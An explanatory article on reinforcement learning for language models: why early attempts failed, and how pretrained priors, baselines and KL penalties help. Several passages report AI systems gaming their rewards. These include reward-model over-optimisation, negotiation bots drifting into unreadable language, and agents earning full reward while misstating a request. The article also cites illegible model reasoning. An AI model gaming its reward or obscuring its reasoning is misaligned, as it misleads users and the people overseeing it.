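# Why reinforcement learning on text stopped collapsing: the role of the pretrained language model

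## What is reinforcement learning on text, and what does collapse mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. In RL on text, the program is a language model and the actions are the pieces of text it produces. Developers now use RL as a standard late stage in building chatbots and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer it. For a long time, RL on text worked badly. Training runs made no progress, or earned high scores with text that nobody would want to read, and people came to use "collapse" for several different failures. The method became practical once developers started from a large language model that had already learned to predict ordinary text.

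### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model can process text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string is now three symbols long instead of eight, and the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. Applied to English and large amounts of internet text, the same procedure turns an alphabet of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words have their own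 token.

Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining consists of showing the model an enormous collection of text and adjusting its parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is a base model. Multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ after a prompt $x$:

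$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If a model assigns "good" a probability of 0.1 as the first token of a reply, and "morning" a probability of 0.4 after "good", then the probability that the reply begins "good morning" is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Multiplying in the same way through the last token gives the probability of the whole reply, so a next-token predictor also defines a probability distribution over complete texts. The pretrained prior is the model's distribution before RL begins.

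That distribution reflects what tends to follow what on the internet, which is often unhelpful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The simplest fix is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is more next-token training on chosen examples of good answers. SFT needs somebody to supply those answers, while RL only needs somebody, or something, to score the answers the model produces.

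### Writing as a series of actions

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) maps the vocabulary of RL onto text. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the language model itself. The environment adds no randomness, since choosing a token simply appends it to the text.

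The reward normally arrives only when the text is complete. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) sets the reward to zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. A single score is therefore the feedback on what may be thousands of separate choices.

The idea predates today's large models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Keneshloo, Shi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed work that already treated summarisation and translation this way, with a smaller neural network as the policy. RL appealed to researchers partly because they trained their models to predict the next token but judged them with measures such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. They could not use calculus to improve a ROUGE score directly, because the score does not change smoothly with the model's parameters. RL avoids this problem because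 it can use any score.

The goal is to find parameters $\theta$ that make the average reward of the policy's own texts as high as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The oldest method for climbing this objective, and still the core of most current ones, is REINFORCE. It samples a text, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$(r(x, y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

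Here $b$ is a baseline, typically the average reward of recent samples or of other answers to the same prompt. The gradient term is the direction that makes the sampled text more likely. The update makes each token in the text more likely at its position if the text scored above the baseline, and less likely if it scored below. The further the score is from the baseline, the larger the update. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, as Lambert explains, and makes individual updates much less noisy.

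Training is on-policy, meaning that it uses text sampled from the current policy, so a good answer that the policy never samples has no direct influence. The rule also works by comparison, weighting each text by its reward minus the average reward. If the policy attempts a maths problem eight times and fails every time, each text gets a weight of $0 - 0 = 0$. If all eight attempts succeed, each weight is $1 - 1 = 0$. In both cases, the rewards don't change the policy. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward contributes no gradient whenever all the rewards in a group are equal in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular descendant of REINFORCE that samples a group of answers to each prompt. Leaving out the baseline would not help. Eight failures would still give weights of zero, while eight successes would make whichever texts were sampled more likely, an effect that averages to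 zero over many samples.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the GRPO update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, with a multiplier of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 when half succeed, about 0.33 when one does, and zero when none do. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, its answers are all right or all wrong, and so give no update, with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, that happens about two times in three at a 5% success rate, and more than 99% of the time at 0.1%. Even capable models produce many such groups. Using recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would yield no update.

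### Where the reward comes from

Some qualities of a text are easy to recognise but very hard to define. Lambert's example is whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear and helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. Its score is then used as the reward. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, which it trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 examples, followed by training a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and then running RL on 31,000 prompts.

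Other tasks have answers that a program can check. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final number from a response and compare it with 77. For programming tasks, the checker can run the submitted function against known inputs and outputs. Training with rewards from such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it is the main method behind reasoning models. The rewards are usually sparse, meaning that only a completely correct response earns one, although a checker that gives credit for each test passed would provide a denser signal.

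A reward model only approximates human judgment, and enough optimisation tends to find texts that it scores too highly. A check on the final answer is much harder to exploit, but it doesn't evaluate the rest of the response.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Much of the argument about collapse turns on how far training has carried a policy from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

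$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's two probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model can reply only "yes" or "no", and initially gives each reply 50% of the time. After training, it replies "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained model from the original is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or $0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$ nats. If the original model had replied "yes" only 1% of the time, the divergence would be 3.82 nats, about ten times as large. Making a rare output common increases the divergence much more than making a common output more common. The divergence also depends on which model's probabilities are used for the average. Using the original 50/50 model's instead of the trained model's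 gives 0.511 nats rather than 0.368.

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so trainers sample texts from the policy and average the log-ratios. The comparison model, called the reference model, is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from the reference model.

### Three failures with one name

In the first kind of failure, the network never learns. For example, a network with random weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens might be asked a question whose only accepted answer is a particular three-token string. It emits near-random tokens, so each attempt has about a one in a trillion chance of success. Every sample scores zero, so every update is zero, and the network is unchanged after a month of computing. The run is as useless as one in which the network deteriorates, though "collapse" is a slightly odd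 word for it because nothing has gotten worse.

Pretrained models can get stuck in the same way. Clay and colleagues rewarded several of them for producing one exact film quotation. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced it in none of 10,000 samples before RL and none of 10,000 afterwards. When SFT first raised the probability to 42.8%, the same RL raised it to 100%. The task is artificial, but the comparison is clean because the only difference was whether the starting model ever produced the quotation.

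In language drift, by contrast, the reward does rise. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes dialogue agents that learn from human text, then train for success at a task, and slowly lose the grammar and meaning of the language they started with. For example, two programs might earn a reward whenever one books the flight the other asked for. At first the request reads "I would like to fly to Paris on Monday." Later it reads "paris paris monday to to", and more of the bookings are correct. Later still it reads "Please book Rome for Tuesday", the partner books Paris for Monday, and both earn the full reward. The second message is unreadable, while the third is fluent but misstates the request, which is arguably worse. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measures the loss of grammar and the loss of meaning separately,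 as structural and semantic drift. Fixing one may not fix the other. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports that a reward for fluent text reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning.

Language drift still occurs. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite a mild case from Anthropic's Claude models ("Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" instead of "Only owners can merge") and an illegible stretch of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5. They define drift as the KL divergence of the model from human language, averaged over prompts, and prove that RL on final answers puts no upper limit on it. The reward depends only on how often the model reaches the right answer, so the reasoning can turn into anything that still leads there. SFT does limit drift, because it trains the model towards a fixed set of examples. The theorem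 only covers what the reward permits, so how much drift a real run produces has to be measured.

The last failure, distribution collapse, can happen while every sentence remains fluent and true. Suppose a model writes birthday greetings, and a flawless judge scores one of them 0.91 and a thousand others 0.90. The policy with the highest average reward writes the 0.91 greeting for everybody. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this follows from the objective. Any probability on a lower-scoring text reduces the average, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best text, or on the best few if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent this. Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for collapse when people want only a single correct answer, as with a maths problem,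 but note that a model which keeps its full distribution also keeps a usable measure of its own uncertainty.

Drift and distribution collapse overlap in practice. Korbak and colleagues count lost fluency, along with lost variety, as a symptom of distribution collapse. The two are still worth distinguishing because they can change the distribution over tokens in opposite ways. In the translation game of *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, unconstrained RL made this distribution flatter and the text more repetitive. Adding the fluency reward made the distribution much sharper than that of natural language, concentrating it on common grammatical words.

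The usual explanation of why RL on text became workable has two parts. First, a pretrained model already produces some good answers (it has "coverage" of them), so some samples earn reward and the first failure goes away. But the objective $J(\theta)$ doesn't include the starting model, and a policy that starts out fluent and varied can still drift or narrow during training. The second part is the KL penalty, which is supposed to limit both problems by adding the starting model to the objective. On this account both parts are needed, because a penalty for leaving a randomly initialised network would only preserve noise. However, Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off entirely, which this explanation does not easily account for.

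## Why did reinforcement learning on text fail before large pretrained models?

Before large language models existed, researchers who tried RL on text started either with a randomly initialized network, which almost never received a reward, or with a small network already trained on example texts for the task. The small pretrained networks learned, but they usually gained only a few points on an automatic score, and some wrote worse prose afterwards. In one translation system, replacing the reward with a constant made almost no difference.

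### Searching for a sentence at random

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook trained small networks to write headlines, translate German talks into English and caption photographs. Next-word training shows a network only the correct preceding words, but a network writing on its own has to continue from words it chose itself, so one mistake can lead to another. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias, and they wanted to use RL because it avoids the mismatch by training on the network's own text. The rewards were ROUGE for the headlines and, for the other two tasks, BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a human reference.

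The obstacle was the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of $W$ words, there are $W^T$ sequences of $T$ words, and Ranzato and colleagues put $W$ at about $10^4$ and $T$ at 10 to 30. For a 20-word sentence, that gives

$$(10^4)^{20} = 10^{80}$$

sequences. A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{27}$.

The count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because many different sentences are acceptable and these scores give partial credit. But even partial credit is rare for a network that starts from random. Ranzato and colleagues scored headlines with ROUGE-2, the share of neighbouring word pairs in the reference that also appear in the output. The output vocabulary had 6,828 words. A typical reference had 10 words, or nine pairs, and the network could write up to 15 words, or 14 pairs. If it picks words uniformly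 at random, its chance of matching even one pair is about 14 × 9 / 6,828², or one in 370,000. The training set held 179,414 headlines, so a network that attempted each one once would more likely than not score zero on all of them. Ranzato and colleagues report that they never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time.

Next-word training greatly improves these odds. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step. Ranzato and colleagues report a perplexity of about 50 for a trained model on one of their data sets, against about 10,000 for a random one. Over 20 words, that cuts the effective number of sequences from $10^{80}$ to $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$. That is still too many to search, but RL only needs samples that earn different scores, and samples from a trained model share enough words with the reference to do so.

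Their method, MIXER, therefore begins with next-word training and hands over to REINFORCE gradually. For headlines, the schedule ran as follows:

1. Train on human headlines by next-word prediction for 20 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep next-word training for all but the last two words of each headline, and let the network write those two itself, with REINFORCE adjusting them according to the final score.
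3. Extend the part under REINFORCE to the last four words for five passes, then the last six, and so on until it covers the whole headline.

At the start of the handover, the network searches over only two words, and everything before them is correct, so any change in score must come from one of those two choices. Ranzato and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of training without this schedule was not enough for the network to start learning.

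MIXER raised the ROUGE-2 score for headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, and the BLEU scores for translation from 17.74 to 20.73 and for captions from 27.8 to 29.16. It is less clear how much of this came from the reward. Ranzato and colleagues also tested Data as Demonstrator, a method without a reward that sometimes feeds the network its own words during training but still teaches it to predict the reference. It scored 20.12 on translation, which is about four fifths of the improvement MIXER made, but did worse than plain next-word training on headlines.

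The gains were also narrow. The headline network trained for ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the network trained without RL. Training for BLEU instead raised that score to 9.32. Training for ROUGE lowered BLEU even though both metrics count the words a headline shares with a reference headline, and neither measures whether the headline is good English.

### A reward for success is not a reward for English

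The search problem disappears if the task accepts almost any message. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a game of this kind for two networks with random weights, an answerer and a questioner. The answerer receives one of 64 objects, such as a green dotted square, each defined by one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. The questioner cannot see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and style. They exchange single symbols for two rounds, and then the questioner names two values. Both networks receive a reward of 1 if the values are right and −10 if they are wrong. The symbols have no meaning at first, and the training uses no human text.

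With REINFORCE, the pair earned near-perfect rewards on the training objects in every version of the game. Any code that distinguished the objects would earn the full reward, so the pair did not have to find a particular sentence, as a model does when a program compares its headline with a reference.

The codes were nothing like a human language. When each network had 64 symbols, the answerer's messages hardly depended on the questions. Instead, it used pairs of symbols to stand for whole objects. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. This code was useless for objects that had not come up in training, and the two networks got both attributes of those objects right only 25.6% of the time.

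Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner and 12 for the answerer, exactly enough for one symbol per attribute and one per value. Training didn't find that code. The meaning of a symbol still shifted with the question and the round, and success on new objects was 38.5%. They got a consistent code only after they reduced the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that it could no longer use the same symbol differently in each round. Success on new objects then rose to 74.4%. These percentages are rough because the test set had only about 13 objects, but the differences are large.

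Even the final code assigned its symbols arbitrarily. Limits on vocabulary and memory pushed the networks towards a code with reusable parts, which is one feature of human language, but no such limit could make them call blue things "blue". That word's meaning depends on how English speakers use it, and the reward contained no information about English speakers.

Starting from human text does not solve the problem if the reward still doesn't depend on the quality of the language. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They trained a network to imitate these conversations, then used RL to improve its deals by having it bargain with a copy of itself. When they updated both copies, the conversations diverged from human language. Facebook's *Deal or no deal training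 AI bots to negotiate* describes this as the agents developing "their own language for negotiating".

Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces a sample of the dialogue published by The Atlantic. One agent repeats variations on "i can i i everything else", and the other answers with "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps going. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that such exchanges sometimes still ended in a deal. It is doubtful that they amount to a language, and the linguist who discussed them on Language Log thought they probably had little in common with human languages. Later coverage claimed that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm. According to *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, the researcher Dhruv Batra called that coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" because the team had merely changed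 the parameters of an experiment.

Lewis and colleagues updated only one agent and froze the other, which had been trained to imitate humans, so that a private code would no longer get a useful reply. They also made one supervised update on human conversations after every four RL updates. The agent's messages stayed readable, and its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

The fix preserved the agent's language better than its negotiating skill. The RL agent averaged 7.1 points out of 10 against the frozen imitator, which scored about 5.4 against itself. But against people, the RL agent averaged 4.3, slightly less than the imitator's 4.7. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The imitator often gave in to this, but people walked away, and only 67.3% of the RL agent's talks with them ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% of the imitator's. A planning step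 that simulated the rest of the conversation before each message let the RL agent outscore its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2, but the share of talks ending in a deal dropped to 57.2%.

A single network summarising news articles could also lose readability. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE as the reward, and RL produced much higher ROUGE scores than next-word training. But *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that human readers gave the summaries from pure RL an average of 4.18 for readability, against 6.76 for those from next-word training. The RL summaries also scored lower on relevance, at 6.32 against 7.14, even though ROUGE is meant to measure how well a summary covers the important content.

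Paulus and colleagues got the best of both by minimising a weighted sum of the two training losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{rl}} + (1 - \gamma) L_{\text{ml}}$$

Here $L_{\text{rl}}$ falls as the ROUGE reward rises, $L_{\text{ml}}$ is the ordinary next-word loss on human summaries, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The model trained on both losses scored 7.04 for readability and 7.45 for relevance, higher than models trained on either loss alone. The combined loss keeps human text in the training throughout RL, as do the interleaved updates of Lewis and colleagues. Jaques and colleagues, and later Ziegler and colleagues, used a KL penalty for much the same purpose.

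### Putting human text into the reward

If the reward contains too little information about human text, one solution is to add more. A generative adversarial network (GAN) does this with two networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples. For text, the discriminator's output can serve as the generator's reward. Researchers had tried this for several years, but they almost always trained the generator on next-word prediction first, then did so little adversarial training that it barely changed.

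ScratchGAN is the main counterexample to the claim that RL on text needs a pretrained model. *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019), by de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a generator that learned to write news sentences by REINFORCE, without any next-word training. Most of what the team tried failed, and the version that worked depended on three things.

**Dense rewards.** A discriminator that scores only whole sentences doesn't help at first, because a random network's output is so obviously fake that every sample gets the same low score, and REINFORCE has no differences to learn from. ScratchGAN's discriminator instead estimates, after each word, the probability $D$ that the text so far is human-written. The reward for that word is $2D - 1$, which runs from −1 for text that is certainly fake to 1 for text that is certainly human. If the generator writes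 "the minister of of", the first three words can earn good rewards and the fourth a bad one. With a perfect discriminator, the network could in principle choose the first word, then the second, and so on. For 20 words and a vocabulary of 10,000, that means comparing 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 options instead of $10^{80}$.

REINFORCE updates are very noisy because each one depends on which texts the network happened to sample. Large batches reduce the noise by averaging over many samples, and a generator can produce as many as the compute budget allows. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added their improvements one by one, large batches made the biggest difference.

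A **regularised discriminator** is trained with techniques that discourage it from memorising its training data. A discriminator that had memorised the real sentences could reject all others, including good new ones, and the rewards would become uninformative again.

On a collection of news sentences with a vocabulary of about 5,700 words, ScratchGAN reached a perplexity of 154, compared with 5,725 for a random network and 42 for a network with ordinary next-word training. This comparison favours next-word training, which minimises perplexity directly. ScratchGAN did slightly better than the next-word network on a measure of how closely its sentences resembled real ones in overall meaning. Its training was also surprisingly stable, with no collapse in any of 50 runs from different random seeds. But de Masson d'Autume and colleagues acknowledge that its sentences were not always grammatical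 or coherent.

This exception is real but limited. The generator only had to produce sentences that resembled the news, not answer questions or translate, so the experiment does not show that RL from random weights can learn a task and a language together. Some versions also used GloVe vectors, which are numerical representations of words learned beforehand from a large text collection. "From scratch" therefore means without next-token pretraining, not necessarily without any pretraining. The discriminator also learned from the same human sentences that an ordinary language model would have used, so the generator still learned from human text, but through the reward instead of its starting weights.

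The two routes are closer than they look. Write $p^*(y)$ for the probability that human writing assigns to a text $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the network's probability. Now suppose the reward is the ratio $p^*(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, which is high for texts that people write more often than the network does. The average REINFORCE update is then

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y p^*(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

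The network's own probability cancels, so the right-hand side equals the average update of next-token training on human text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues use this identity to present next-token training as a special case of RL with an unusual reward.

Nobody can compute the ratio in this identity, and even if somebody could, a random network would practically never sample a text with a high ratio. Next-token training avoids both problems because it gets the same average update from a collection of human-written texts instead of from the network's own samples.

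*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) reports that dense rewards are unnecessary if the starting model is good and sampling is cautious. It started from T5-small, a pretrained network with 60 million parameters, and rewarded each text with a 1 if the discriminator judged it human and a 0 otherwise. Ordinary sampling picks a very improbable word somewhere in almost every 20-word text. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less probable words less often, made training more stable. The resulting models compared favourably with next-word training on three tasks, which earlier language GANs had generally failed to do.

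### Did the reward do anything?

By 2019, many translation systems used a round of RL after ordinary training, and papers regularly reported small improvements. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that the reward might have contributed very little to these improvements.

Choshen and colleagues first simulated a single decision, the choice of one token from a vocabulary of 30,715. To make it realistic, they took the starting probabilities from a pretrained translation model. They gave a reward of 2 to one token, which they designated as correct. The ten tokens that the model initially ranked highest got a reward of 1, as passable alternatives, and all others got nothing. This is much easier than real translation, since the reward is noise-free and the network has only one choice to learn. They also used a learning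 rate of 0.1, roughly a thousand times the usual value, because nothing smaller produced any improvement.

REINFORCE still had trouble. It moved the correct token to the top when that token started in second place, but not within 100,000 steps when it started in third or fourth. When the token started below fourth place, any rise was hard to see even after a million steps, about the length of a real training run. Choshen and colleagues conclude, a little less strictly, that improvement is likely only when the correct token is among the top two or three.

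A token with a probability of 0.0001 comes up only about once in 10,000 attempts. Meanwhile, passable tokens come up constantly, and each appearance earns a positive reward that makes them more likely. The correct token's probability therefore falls before the network has sampled it and received its higher reward.

Choshen and colleagues estimate that their translation model already ranked the correct token first in about two thirds of cases. In about half of the remaining third, the correct token ranked fourth or lower. By these estimates, RL could at best correct about one token in six, and would be unable to correct another one in six.

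They also noticed that RL made the distribution more concentrated on its most probable tokens, whether or not those tokens deserved it. They call this the peakiness effect, and it occurs even when every token earns the same reward. A model with two tokens is enough to see why. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9, token B has 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. The network stores a number for each token, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In units of the learning rate, the REINFORCE update changes the logits as follows:

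| Sampled token | How often | Change to A's logit | Change to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |

The average change to A's logit is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, as it should be when the reward contains no information. But each update has a 90% chance of being a small step towards A and only a 10% chance of being a large step back. After a few steps towards A, B is even rarer, so the step back becomes less likely. In the simulation with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps. The model had become practically deterministic, often without having found the best token.

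Choshen and colleagues trained a full German–English translation system in the ordinary way, then applied RL with BLEU as the reward. The BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every translation, however good or bad, the score still rose to 30.72. Nearly all of the improvement seems to have come from making the model more confident in what it already preferred. Other rewards did hardly any better, with scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

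### The reassessment

Two years later, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the test had been unfair to RL because Choshen and colleagues had run it on the same kind of text that the model had already trained on, which left little to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated that set-up by pretraining a model on a set of talks and then running RL on the same talks. They also used RL to adapt a model pretrained on a different collection to the talks.

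| Training after pretraining | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| RL with a constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| RL with BLEU as the reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, minus the average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| SFT on reference translations | not tested | 29.38 |

On familiar text, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point, in line with the earlier finding. On the new kind of text, the reward clearly mattered. Ordinary RL with the average reward subtracted gained more than four points, and its best variant gained 4.5. The constant reward gained nothing on either kind of text. A lower learning rate brought only about 0.1 BLEU on the new text. Peakiness cannot explain the gains, because the constant reward increased the probability of the top token more than any other method tested.

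Minimum risk training, the most successful RL method in the comparison, samples several translations of each sentence (here five) and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Raising the probability of one therefore lowers the others, so training shifts probability from bad translations to good ones. The method recovered about three quarters of the improvement that SFT got from the reference translations, although it used only scores, not the references themselves. Choshen and colleagues had proved that this method does not maximise the expected reward. In one small example of theirs, it settles near 0.295 when the best value of the parameter is 0.25, but this error evidently did not matter much in the translation comparison.

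Subtracting the average reward helps for a similar reason. BLEU is never negative, so without the subtraction REINFORCE raises the probability of even poor translations and lowers that of tokens the network hasn't sampled. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that the subtraction, along with a higher sampling temperature, moved more correct tokens up from the lowest ranks. Lower-ranked tokens can therefore rise, although the earlier simulations had suggested that they generally don't. How well this works depends on the set-up. For example, a higher temperature reduced the gains on the new kind of text, where the model already spread its probability over many tokens.

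The disagreement isn't completely resolved. Choshen and colleagues found that subtracting a constant from the reward stopped their system from learning, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer don't explain why a constant reward gained 0.4 points in one laboratory and nothing in the other. But the later results make it hard to argue that RL on small pretrained models only strengthens what the models had already learned. With an informative reward, RL can also adapt a translation model to a new kind of text.

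Both papers agree about the starting point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that all of their methods would fail if training started from random weights, because no sampled translation would earn a reward above zero. Their pretrained model began with a score of 20.35 even on the unfamiliar talks, so many of its samples were already partly right, and the better ones could earn higher rewards than the worse ones.

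## How does a pretrained model make reward reachable?

RL can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, how well RL can learn from a prompt depends on the total probability $p$ that the policy gives to correct answers.

If a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average to produce its first correct answer, and a group of eight samples contains at least one correct answer with probability $1-(1-p)^8$.

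| $p$ | Average attempts until the first success | Chance of a success in a group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 29 | 25% |
| 0.005 | 200 | 4% |
| $10^{-80}$ | $10^{80}$ | $8 \times 10^{-80}$ |

The last row is the earlier case of a random network that has to write one particular 20-word sentence. In the middle row's case, a model that makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 such problems in a training step would still solve about 39 of them. Each success makes similar ones more likely, so the model should solve more in later steps.

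A model doesn't have to be very good at a task to reach the middle row. If it gives each word of the 20-word sentence a probability of 77%, it writes the whole sentence about once in 200 attempts, since $0.77^{20}$ is about 0.005. At 85% per word, it succeeds about once in 26 attempts. Most tasks also accept many answers, whose probabilities add up.

The value of $p$ also depends on how many tokens the model may write. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines $p$ as the chance that the model reaches a correct solution within a fixed number of tokens. A model that usually needs 3,000 tokens to solve a problem will have a $p$ near zero if the limit is 500.

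Finding the first successes can cost more than everything that follows. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each prompt has one correct response. If the base model gives that response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a variant of REINFORCE can raise it to $1-\varepsilon$ after scoring about

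$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

responses, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two terms in brackets are 200 and 20, so the starting probability accounts for most of the cost.

### Measuring coverage

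Coverage extends this idea from one prompt to a whole set. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define the response coverage of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. This is the average number of attempts needed to see a best response, so a lower number means better coverage. Hard prompts dominate it. If a policy succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in 200 attempts on another, its average success rate is about 25%, but its coverage is $(2 + 200)/2 = 101$.

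Coverage limits how well a model can do without further training. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its chance of missing every best answer is at most $\mathcal{C}_\pi / N$, so in this example about 1,000 samples per prompt would bring the failure rate below roughly 10%.

### Can a cleverer search replace a good starting model?

An algorithm that looked for informative answers, instead of waiting for good ones to turn up, might need less coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examine this possibility. Their target is the policy $\pi^*_\beta$ that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the probabilities that the two policies give to any response:

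$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the target policy writes a certain proof half the time and the starting model writes it once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is at least 5,000.

Foster and colleagues count two costs separately. $T_{\text{data}}$ is the number of rewards the algorithm requests, which matters when people do the scoring. $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of responses it samples, which they use as a measure of computation. They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either request rewards for a large fraction of all possible responses or draw a number of samples on the order of

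$$T_{\text{comp}} \gtrsim \min\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{1/(2\beta)}\}$$

This form assumes that rewards have a range of 1 and that the model has enough features. The exponential term appears because a strong KL penalty keeps the target close to the starting model, so there is less to search for.

In the proof, only one response among an enormous number has high reward. The starting model rarely produces it, and adjusted versions of the model rarely do either, unless the adjustment already points almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm can try directions one by one, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features, or it can sample from the starting model about $C_{\text{cov}}$ times until the response appears.

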